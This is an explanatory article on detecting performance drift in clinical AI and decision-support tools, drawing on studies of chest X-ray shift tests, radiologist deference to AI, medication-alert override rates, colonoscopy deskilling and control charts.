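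The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected an increase in male patients only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the images, which would raise the share of men to 70% if half the patients were men to begin with. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. This is expected, because the smallest detectable distance between the sets shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images. A set one-eighth the size needs a shift 2.8 times as large, which would mean replacing more than 100% of the images. The arrival of COVID-19 must have been a large shift for the test to detect it with 500 images.

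Trillium's data average about 4,000 X-rays a month. A hospital with a tenth of that volume would need ten months to fill a window of 4,000, and by then a fault could have affected thousands of patients. A smaller hospital therefore has to choose between testing often and detecting modest shifts.

Sensitivity also depends on which numbers the test uses. Kore and colleagues found the classifier's outputs nearly as sensitive as the combined list. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that tests on outputs detected fewer than 5% of shifts in the balance of men and women on chest X-rays. On mammograms, with 250 examinations per test, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all tests on image features detected at least 80%. Tests on outputs did better when the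 disease became more or less common, because the classifier measures disease. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* adds that tests on outputs lose power as the classifier becomes less accurate and more in need of monitoring.

### Alarms without harm

Most of Kore and colleagues' artificial shifts left the AUROC almost unchanged, including some that the tests detected. A hospital that retrained its model after each of these alarms would have wasted effort and might have made a working model worse. The researchers instead see an alarm as a reason to obtain labels and measure performance again.

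Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of images that experts must label. A second classifier learns to tell recent images from reference images, and experts label only those it most confidently identifies as recent. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. Its accuracy on these images is not an estimate of its overall accuracy, because the method deliberately selects unusual patients. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) reviews methods that estimate accuracy without labels, but researchers had not yet evaluated the classification methods on medical images.

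An alarm can also show that a performance check is out of date. Suppose a model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women, matching its patient mix. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate is 18.8%, but the measured rate will stay at 9.2% unless the hospital changes its sample. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring inputs even when labels are available.

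Knowing the type of shift helps a team choose a response. Roschewitz and colleagues use the classifier's outputs to estimate how common the disease is now, resample the reference images to match, and repeat the test. If the difference disappears, the disease has become more or less common, and recalibrating the outputs may be enough. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and the team may need to retrain the model or correct the images.

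Even when the method correctly identifies a change, it does not show whether clinicians caused it. If emergency doctors begin to X-ray every patient with a cough, a smaller share of the X-rays will show pneumonia, and the method should report a change in disease frequency. A team could easily conclude that fewer people had pneumonia. It would need the number of X-rays per emergency visit to see that doctors had lowered their threshold for ordering one.

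No test on images alone can detect a change in the diagnosis an image suggests. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a patchy haze that a radiologist would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 afterwards. If such images stayed equally common, their distribution would be the same and none of the tests described above would detect the change.

### The same method on hospital records

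In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues applied the method to the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals, two of them part of Trillium. Their model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 items such as laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. To detect shifts, they ran MMD on the model's outputs.

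The researchers detected no shift when they analysed the pandemic as a whole. But with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months can dilute a disturbance that lasts a few weeks, but a short window contains fewer patients, so it detects only large changes.

The researchers attribute some of the other shifts, detected at one hospital in 2015 and 2018, to changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests. BNP is a marker of heart strain, and doctors use D-dimer to help rule out blood clots. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but this produced no shift. In this comparison, changes in the number of tests affected the model's outputs more than a change in the test itself.

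These shifts also lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12, and some other diagnostic groups had larger drops. When a test result was missing, the model used the patient's previous result if there was one, so less frequent testing would have made its inputs older. The paper doesn't explain why the number of tests fell. Doctors may have changed their habits, or the hospital may have restricted the tests.

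Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever they detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or keeping the model locked during the pandemic. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time, and raised an alarm at p < 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05.

The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model, but its AUROCs for individual diagnostic groups lie between 0.75 and 0.87. Even if the retrained model reached 0.87, the locked model would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The 0.44 may be a misprint or may measure something other than a plain difference, but the result is still evidence that the retrained model did better than the locked one.

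Retraining also fits the model to clinicians' recent behaviour. If doctors order fewer D-dimer tests for three months because of a supply problem, a model retrained on those months learns a pattern that will soon disappear. Subasri and colleagues list overfitting, the loss of older knowledge and feedback loops among the risks of retraining. Their simulation could not show a feedback loop because no clinician saw the predictions.

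### Clinicians' traces in images and records

Clinicians have fewer ways to influence X-rays than laboratory records. They decide who gets an X-ray, how to position the patient, and whether to use a portable machine. After that, the pixels depend on the body and the equipment.

However, X-rays can also show signs of treatment. Dombrowski and colleagues describe classifiers for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest tube doctors insert to treat it, and pneumonia classifiers that relied on markers of portable X-rays in intensive care. If doctors began to treat more collapsed lungs without a tube, a pneumothorax classifier that relied on the tube would miss more cases, even though the disease looked the same.

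Kore and colleagues' data probably understate such effects. They kept fewer than half of their 527,887 initial images, using only the last frontal view in each study taken on one of the ten most-used machines. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes some of the variation that staff introduce in daily work.

The first causes to check after an alarm on images are therefore changes in the patients, the equipment or the choice of whom to X-ray. After an alarm on records, it makes sense to start by counting the orders. In radiology, however, clinicians influence the labels most, because the label is usually the radiologist's own report.

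### When agreement goes up and accuracy goes down

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The societies accept the radiologist's final report as a substitute for ground truth in continuous monitoring, but caution that such labels may be weaker than those from the original validation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with reports was fairly common because it is relatively simple. Ten participants did no monitoring, as many of their AI projects were still in early validation.

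The comparison assumes that the radiologist reached a conclusion independently. In practice the radiologist has often seen the AI's output first. Suppose an AI is correct in a share *a* of X-rays, a radiologist working alone is correct in a share *r*, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that in a share *d* of cases the radiologist simply adopts the AI's answer. For a yes-or-no finding:

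agreement = *d* + (1 − *d*) × [*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)]

If the radiologist always defers to the AI (*d* = 1), agreement is 100% however bad the AI is. The table applies the formula to 1,000 X-rays a year. Working alone, the radiologist would be correct 95% of the time in both years, but in the second year the AI is less accurate and the radiologist defers to it more often.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Year 1 | Year 2 |
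|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 900 | 800 |
| Radiologist adopts the AI's answer | 200 | 600 |
| AI and report agree | 888 | 908 |
| AI wrong, report right | 76 | 76 |
| AI and report both wrong | 24 | 124 |
| Report correct | 940 | 860 |

Agreement between the AI and the reports rises from 88.8% to 90.8%, even though the AI's errors double and the reports become less accurate. A team that reviews only the disagreements would also be reassured, because it would find 76 AI errors in each year. The new errors are all in cases where the AI and the report agree, and nobody has a reason to review those cases again.

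Experiments suggest that radiologists can defer this much to software. In a mammography study that *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises, readers classified about 80% of images correctly when the software's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was deliberately wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, found a smaller effect. Trainees chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments with correct AI estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Both settings were artificial, and readers may be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

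Brady and colleagues cite a study in which doctors rated the same information about a chest X-ray as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI. If radiologists distrust a good model, they agree with it less often, and the model appears to have drifted.

How often the AI is right in a disagreement also depends on who is reading the image. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior trainees and 55% of those with consultants. Agreement could therefore change when a hospital replaces consultants with trainees on the night shift, even if the AI performs as before.

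One remedy is to have radiologists record their findings before they see the AI's output. In the Singapore study, agreement on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior trainees after they saw the AI's output, and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. Neither rise was statistically significant. In the example above, agreement with independent readings would fall from 86% to 77%, which would reveal the AI's decline.

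Having radiologists record a reading before they see the AI's output would take time if they did it for every X-ray, but a random 5% might be enough. Patients would lose little if the radiologist then saw the output before signing the final report. Blind reading is harder with triage software, which moves suspicious images to the top of the list and so reveals its output. The readings also depend on the radiologists' skill, which may change after long use of AI.

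The other remedy is to have experts adjudicate a random sample of cases, including those where the AI and the report agree. In the example, experts who reviewed 200 X-rays a year would expect to find about 20 AI errors in the first year and 40 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Rare findings need a larger or more targeted sample, since 200 X-rays would contain only about four cases of a condition that affects 2% of patients. The experts should not see the AI's output either, because their opinion would then not be independent of it. In the fracture study, agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance.

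Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating a model on fresh local data at least once a year where real-time monitoring is limited, and suggest random samples with verified answers as one possible check. Harm can accumulate between yearly checks, which is the main reason to also track faster but weaker signals.

### Monitoring across two NHS organisations

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (September 2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues combined three such signals: the input images, the AI's outputs and readers' agreement with the AI. They tested the system with two commercial chest X-ray products in a simulation on archived X-rays from two large NHS organisations in the UK, 898 from the first and 564 from the second. The system is federated, meaning that each site processes its own images and shares only summary results.

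To check the inputs, the researchers reduced each image to 27 numbers and measured how far it lay from the centre of the whole set. They flagged 78 of the 898 images (8.7%) at the first site. Most had visible quality problems, especially poor positioning, so the method could help staff find X-rays that need repeating. But the count is not evidence about drift, because the researchers used the same images to set the threshold at a level that slightly fewer than 10% would exceed. Unlike Kore and colleagues, who compared one period with another, they looked for unusual single images.

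To monitor the outputs, the researchers ran control charts for each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report it. Four findings triggered an alarm across the two products, including more reports of one kind of lung opacity and fewer of calcium in the aorta. Each chart had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, which would produce about four false alarms on average. Without labels, the study cannot show whether any of the four alarms was real.

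The third signal came from four readers at each site. Over three months, each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions and either accepted the AI's output in full or rejected it. At the first site, where experienced reporting radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, acceptance stayed near 72%. At the second, where senior trainee radiologists fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session (*P* = .020). For a typical reader, this means a rise from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

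The vendors did not update their products during the study, and the X-rays were a random sample from an archive, so the rise in acceptance probably came from the readers or from chance differences in case difficulty rather than from the models. One reader accepted more over time, another accepted less, and none crossed the limits on their individual control charts.

The paper's abstract says the trend suggests automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The results section is more careful and says the readers may instead have learned when to trust the AI. Adjudicating the 180 X-rays at the second site would have helped to decide between these explanations by showing whether the additional outputs the readers accepted were mainly correct.

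The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so the results for inputs and outputs cover only the first site. Readers' behaviour seemed to change at the second site, but the study has no record of the images or the AI's outputs there from that time. Luis and colleagues acknowledge this loss and recommend keeping data for longer and archiving it automatically. Several of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, and they present the study as a test of feasibility. It shows that hospitals can collect the three signals together, but it does not yet show that the alarms identify models that have become less accurate.

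## Medication warnings: override rates that change while the rules stay fixed

Radiologists can start to agree with an AI more often even while the AI gets worse. Medication warnings raise the same problem in a simpler setting, because they come from written rules that, like a locked model, stay the same until someone edits them. When a clinician orders a drug, the system compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies and other drugs, and displays a warning if a rule matches. The clinician then changes the order or overrides the warning. If the override rate changes while the rules stay the same, the cause probably lies in the patients, their records or the clinicians.

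### A decade of allergy warnings in Boston

*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) examined 611,192 drug-allergy warnings for inpatients at two large Boston hospitals. Clinicians overrode 83.3% of the warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar rise elsewhere, from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, although the 2001 figure comes from only 105 warnings.

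The Boston hospitals made small additions to their rules over the decade but no major systematic changes. New rules could still have raised the override rate if they mostly produced unhelpful warnings. But even if clinicians had overridden every warning from the new rules, those warnings would have had to make up about a quarter of the 2013 total to lift the rate from 83.3% to 87.6%. One of the most common pairings, a recorded allergy to the painkiller Percocet and an order for hydromorphone, produced 2.6% of all warnings. Reaching a quarter would take about ten new pairings that common, which is more than small additions would be expected to include.

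A change in the mix of drugs doesn't explain much either. Opioids triggered about a third of allergy warnings at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s and almost half across both hospitals in 2004–2013. But clinicians overrode 88.7% of opioid warnings compared with roughly 84% of warnings for all other drugs, so a rise of 15 percentage points in the opioid share would add less than one point to the overall override rate. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) also reports that the override rate for opioid warnings itself rose, reaching 89.7% in 2013.

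An increase in repeated warnings is a more likely explanation for the rise in overrides. About 72% of all warnings were repeats, and clinicians overrode 89.7% of these, compared with 77.4% of first-time warnings. The share of repeats would have had to grow by 35 percentage points to account for the whole rise, but growth of 10 points would account for more than a quarter of it. Topaz and colleagues don't give the share of repeats for each year.

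The repeats also suggest how a fixed rule can become less accurate. In about half of the overrides with a recorded reason, the clinician wrote that the patient had already tolerated the drug. The rule had worked as written, but the allergy list was probably wrong or out of date. Clinicians kept overriding such warnings without deleting the entry, and several hospital doctors said they didn't know their patients well enough to remove an allergy. Deleted entries can also come back. Légat and colleagues describe a hospital where skin tests had ruled out penicillin allergy in a group of patients, but 20 of the 55 who returned within a year had the allergy on their record again without good reason. If errors build up on the lists, the share of false warnings grows, and this drift comes from how staff keep records.

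Topaz and colleagues call the rise in overrides alarming and suggest that alert fatigue is growing, meaning that clinicians pay less attention to warnings because they see so many. But they did not review patients' charts, so they could not tell whether the extra overrides were mistakes.

### Two ways to reach 78%

Here, a warning is true if an expert with the full record would have changed the order, and false otherwise. Suppose 40% of warnings are true, and clinicians override 30% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. The override rate is 66%, and a year later it is 78%. The table shows two changes that would each produce this figure.

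| Per 1,000 warnings | Year 1 | Year 2, if fewer warnings are true | Year 2, if clinicians override more true warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| True warnings overridden | 120 | 60 | 240 |
| False warnings overridden | 540 | 720 | 540 |
| Override rate | 66% | 78% | 78% |
| Share of overrides that were mistakes | 18% | 8% | 31% |

If only 20% of warnings are now true, clinicians are behaving as before, and the hospital should correct its rules or its allergy lists. If 40% are still true, clinicians now override 60% of the true warnings. Twice as many patients as before then receive a drug that should have been changed, and rewriting the rules would not fix that.

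Adjudication can separate the two explanations. If experts review 200 randomly chosen warnings from each year, they should find about 80 true ones in the first year. In the second year they should find about 40 if the warnings became less accurate, or about 80 if the clinicians' behaviour changed instead. A drop from 80 to 40 would rarely arise by chance.

Both changes can also happen together, so it helps to have a general formula. Let *p* be the share of warnings that are true (their PPV), *t* the override rate for true warnings and *f* the override rate for false ones. Then:

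override rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The change between two periods splits exactly into two parts, where "average" means the average of the two periods:

mix = (change in *p*) × (average *t* − average *f*)

behaviour = (average *p*) × (change in *t*) + (1 − average *p*) × (change in *f*)

For example, suppose *p* falls from 40% to 30% while *t* rises from 30% to 45% and *f* stays at 90%. The override rate rises from 66% to 76.5%. The changes in mix and behaviour each contribute 5.25 points, so fixing only one would leave about half of the increase.

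The same method works with more than two kinds of warning, such as first-time and repeated warnings for each drug. A hospital can do that calculation from its logs without expert review. But a rise in overrides within one kind of warning may still mean that those warnings have become less accurate, as it could for the Boston opioid warnings.

### Many overrides are correct

*A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and colleagues, 2016) examined 158,023 drug allergy warnings from a large Boston teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians overrode 81% of them. Reviewers checked a random sample of 250 overrides and considered more than 96% appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are correctly rejecting poor warnings. But if 4% of all the overrides were inappropriate,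 that would still be about 5,000 cases in three years.

The sample contained only overrides, so it can't show how often clinicians overrode a true warning. They overrode about 15% of true warnings if every warning they followed was true, and about 40% if only a quarter were. To find *t*, reviewers must also sample the warnings clinicians followed.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Seoul researchers Park, Chae and colleagues studied an emergency department whose software displays warnings, mostly about doses, without interrupting the doctor or requiring a reason for an override. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 warnings from 20 frequently overridden types. They judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, but considered the doctor's response appropriate in 92.4% of cases.

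Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant warnings (96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%), so they could evidently tell the two apart to some degree. Because only 28 warnings were relevant, the true override rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The researchers chose warning types that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant warnings across the whole system was probably higher than the 7.3% in this sample.

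The Seoul study also shows how much the override rate depends on the definition of an override. According to the computer log, doctors had followed 182 of the 382 warnings. The reviewers found that in 155 of those cases the doctor had removed the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. They counted these as overrides, which raised the total from 200 to 355. An earlier study based on logs alone had found an override rate of 61.9% in the same department, compared with 92.9% in this one. Part of that difference comes from the choice of warnings and a change in the supplier of the rules, but a hospital that changed its definition midway could easily mistake the resulting change in its override rate for a change in behaviour.

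Reviewers' judgements must stay consistent too. In Seoul, the reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a warning was relevant (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded appropriately (0.28). They settled disagreements by discussion.

Reviewers' errors can make clinicians' behaviour appear to change when it hasn't. In the earlier example, the share of true warnings falls from 40% to 20% and clinicians behave as before. If reviewers mislabelled one warning in ten, they would estimate that the share fell from 42% to 26%. Clinicians' override rate for warnings labelled true would rise from 39% to 48%, because a larger share of those warnings would really be false. A team could reduce this problem by having two experts review each warning independently, and by mixing old and new cases so that standards don't shift between periods.

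The design of the warnings must also stay the same for a fair comparison. Topaz and colleagues cite research on drug-interaction warnings at two hospitals, one of which sorted them into tiers by severity. For moderate interactions, clinicians overrode 71% of warnings at that hospital and 90% at the other. For severe interactions, they overrode none at the tiered hospital, where the system did not let them continue without cancelling one of the drugs, and 66% at the other. A design change like this can move the override rate far more than it rose at the Boston hospitals over ten years, even if neither the warnings' accuracy nor the clinicians' attention improves.

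### Alert fatigue in New York clinics

Alert fatigue is a common explanation for rising overrides, but researchers use the term for different processes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two of them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it.

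The study followed 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. It covered about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. The researchers calculated how often each clinician accepted alerts and compared that rate with the clinician's workload, the complexity of their patients and the share of their alerts that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

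Workload made no clear difference to acceptance. Clinicians who saw more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders, and those who saw fewer accepted 21.7%. The number of reminders per visit mattered much more. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate.

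These results are consistent with cognitive overload, but the mix of reminders could explain part of the pattern. Clinicians have often already considered and rejected a reminder that is repeated. For the typical clinician, about 26% of reminders were repeats. If clinicians never accepted a repeat and always treated new reminders the same way, raising that share to 31% would lower acceptance by about 7%. The estimated drop of 10% is larger, which may reflect an additional effect on attention, but its margin of error runs from 5% to 14%, so there may be no such effect. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether the alerts were appropriate, and they treated repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative.

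To test desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders month by month. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. The decline probably happened because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and the paper cites an earlier trial that found it. In that trial, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A hospital therefore can't assume that overrides rise just because a tool has been in use longer.

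Nurse practitioners also accepted more drug warnings than physicians (0.9% versus 0.2%), and the gap remained after adjustment for patient complexity. If a clinic hired more nurse practitioners, its acceptance rate could rise without any clinician changing how they work.

When clinicians already override nearly every warning, the override rate is a poor signal of drift because it has almost no room to rise. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy warnings in 2023. Even if every warning had been false, the rate could have risen by at most 1.1 percentage points. Hospitals also cannot count on complaints like those that led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts, because clinicians may not report a nuisance they can clear quickly. Some clinicians in Boston dismissed allergy warnings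 by typing a single letter as the reason.

### When clinicians respond to falling accuracy

The formula separates the effects of mix and behaviour, but a change in mix may itself cause a change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues discuss probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as doing so proves worthwhile. If a warning system becomes less accurate, clinicians may learn to trust it less and begin to dismiss true warnings along with false ones.

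Suppose the share of true warnings falls from 40% to 20%. After some months of extra false alarms, clinicians override 50% of true warnings, up from 30%, and still override 90% of false ones. The override rate rises from 66% to 82%. The formula attributes 10 of the 16 points to the mix of true and false warnings and 6 to behaviour. But the clinicians changed only because the warnings got worse, so the loss of accuracy caused all 16 points. If a hospital responded to the 6 points by training clinicians to pay more attention, it would leave the cause, the less accurate warnings, in place.

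Timing gives some evidence of the cause. If adjudicated samples show that accuracy fell in March, and clinicians began to dismiss more true warnings in June, the fall in accuracy is the more likely cause. A hospital can also remove poor warnings and see whether clinicians then follow more of the true ones.

The overall override rate is not enough to judge such an experiment. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction warnings. The pharmacists may have become more attentive, but removing the warnings could have produced the same drop without any change in attention. Suppose they had been following 7 warnings in every 100, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would still follow the same 7, now out of 50, and the override rate would be 86%.

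### Endoscopists' unaided detection after AI arrived

Long use of a tool could also change how well clinicians judge cases on their own. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They switched it on or off by date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others.

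The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

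Differences in patients' age and sex don't explain the drop. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause a 6-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to shrink by about 29 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, so that share probably went from slightly above half to slightly below. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate by about half a point. After adjustment for age, sex and whether patients had alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group.

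Working conditions are harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The newly admitted patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

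Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, and by less at the two centres that started near 22%. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

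A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error on that change rules out a fall in the odds as large as the one in Poland.

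The two results could both be right. The endoscopists in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. Neither study had a group of endoscopists who never used AI, so the effect of AI can't be fully separated from other changes over time.

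If the Polish drop does reflect a loss of skill, hospitals that judge an AI by comparing results with and without it may overestimate its benefit. After the software arrived, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without. Before they had any AI, they had found adenomas in 28.4%, although the difference between that rate and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for the same reason.

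van de Sande and colleagues object to treating any such change as simple deskilling. Clinicians may practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and spend the attention on something else, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe only if clinicians can still manage when the AI fails, and recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, along with regular practice with the AI switched off. If detection without AI falls while detection with it holds steady, the endoscopists' own skill is the first thing to check. If only detection with AI falls, the likelier causes are the software and how they use it.

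## A surgical nausea predictor monitored through the pandemic

When a hospital audits endoscopists with and without AI, their detection rates vary by chance, so it needs a rule, such as a control chart provides, for deciding which changes to investigate. In their guide to quality improvement for clinical AI, Feng and colleagues distinguish common-cause from special-cause variation. Common-cause variation is the scatter that remains when nothing has changed, such as the errors a model makes because blood pressure fluctuates. Special-cause variation comes from a change in the system, such as a new treatment guideline. A chart's limits should contain nearly all the common-cause variation, so a value outside them suggests a special cause.

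The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, tests each value separately. Suppose a model predicts nausea after surgery, and a hospital operates on 50 patients a week whose predicted risk averages 20%. The expected count is 10 cases a week, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so limits three standard deviations from the average are about 1.5 and 18.5 cases. If the true risk rises to 28%, the average becomes 14 cases, and the count has only about an 8% chance of crossing the upper limit in any given week. The hospital would wait about three months, on average, for an alarm.

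A CUSUM chart usually detects such a lasting shift sooner because it carries each week's excess forward. Each week, the hospital subtracts 12 (halfway between the 10 cases it expects and the 14 it wants to detect) from the count and adds the result to a running sum. It resets the sum to zero whenever the sum would become negative, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 10. In the table, the true risk rises in week 5.

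| Week | Cases | Cases minus 12 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 16 | 4 | 11 |

The alarm comes in week 9, although no week had more than 16 cases. The sum began to climb in week 5, so the hospital can estimate that the change started around then. A lower limit would trigger the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms. A second sum running in the other direction would detect a fall in cases.

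### A year of blood-culture predictions in Amsterdam

Emergency doctors order blood cultures to look for bacteria. Most come back negative, and contaminated samples lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Researchers at Amsterdam UMC built a tool that estimates the chance of a positive culture from age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results, so that doctors can skip the test in low-risk patients. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues ran the tool in silent mode from October 2021 to September 2022 and compared its predictions with the culture results from 3,035 visits (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, 2023).

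They plotted monthly results on two charts. An individuals chart shows each month's value, and a moving-range chart shows the difference between consecutive months. The average difference sets the limits of the individuals chart, usually at 2.66 times that average on either side of the mean. If consecutive months differ by 0.05 on average, the limits lie 0.13 above and below the mean.

The AUROC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and no month fell outside the limits. Performance was close to the tool's 0.75 to 0.81 in earlier validations, even though 10.8% of the visits involved COVID-19 and the training data contained no such patients. One chart did show the share of patients admitted to hospital falling below its expected range, which Schinkel and colleagues attribute largely to changing COVID-19 practices and possibly to milder illness.

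The AUROC chart, however, could have detected only a large decline. The hospital had about 34 positive cultures a month, so few that chance moves the monthly AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction. Limits set three standard deviations to either side would run from roughly 0.63 to 0.93, so a month at 0.68 was within them, and a lasting fall of 0.05 could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

Schinkel and colleagues also take the tool's stable Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A tool that gave every patient the average risk of 13.4% would score 0.116, which is not much worse. The Brier score also reflects both calibration and the ability to rank patients, so comparing predicted and observed rates within bands of risk would have tested calibration more directly.

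The tool ran silently, so its predictions could not affect who had a culture. Once doctors use it, they will skip cultures in some low-risk patients, and the hospital will no longer learn whether its predictions for those patients were right. When a model prompts treatment, the missing outcomes are instead mostly those of high-risk patients.

### Why untreated patients can mislead

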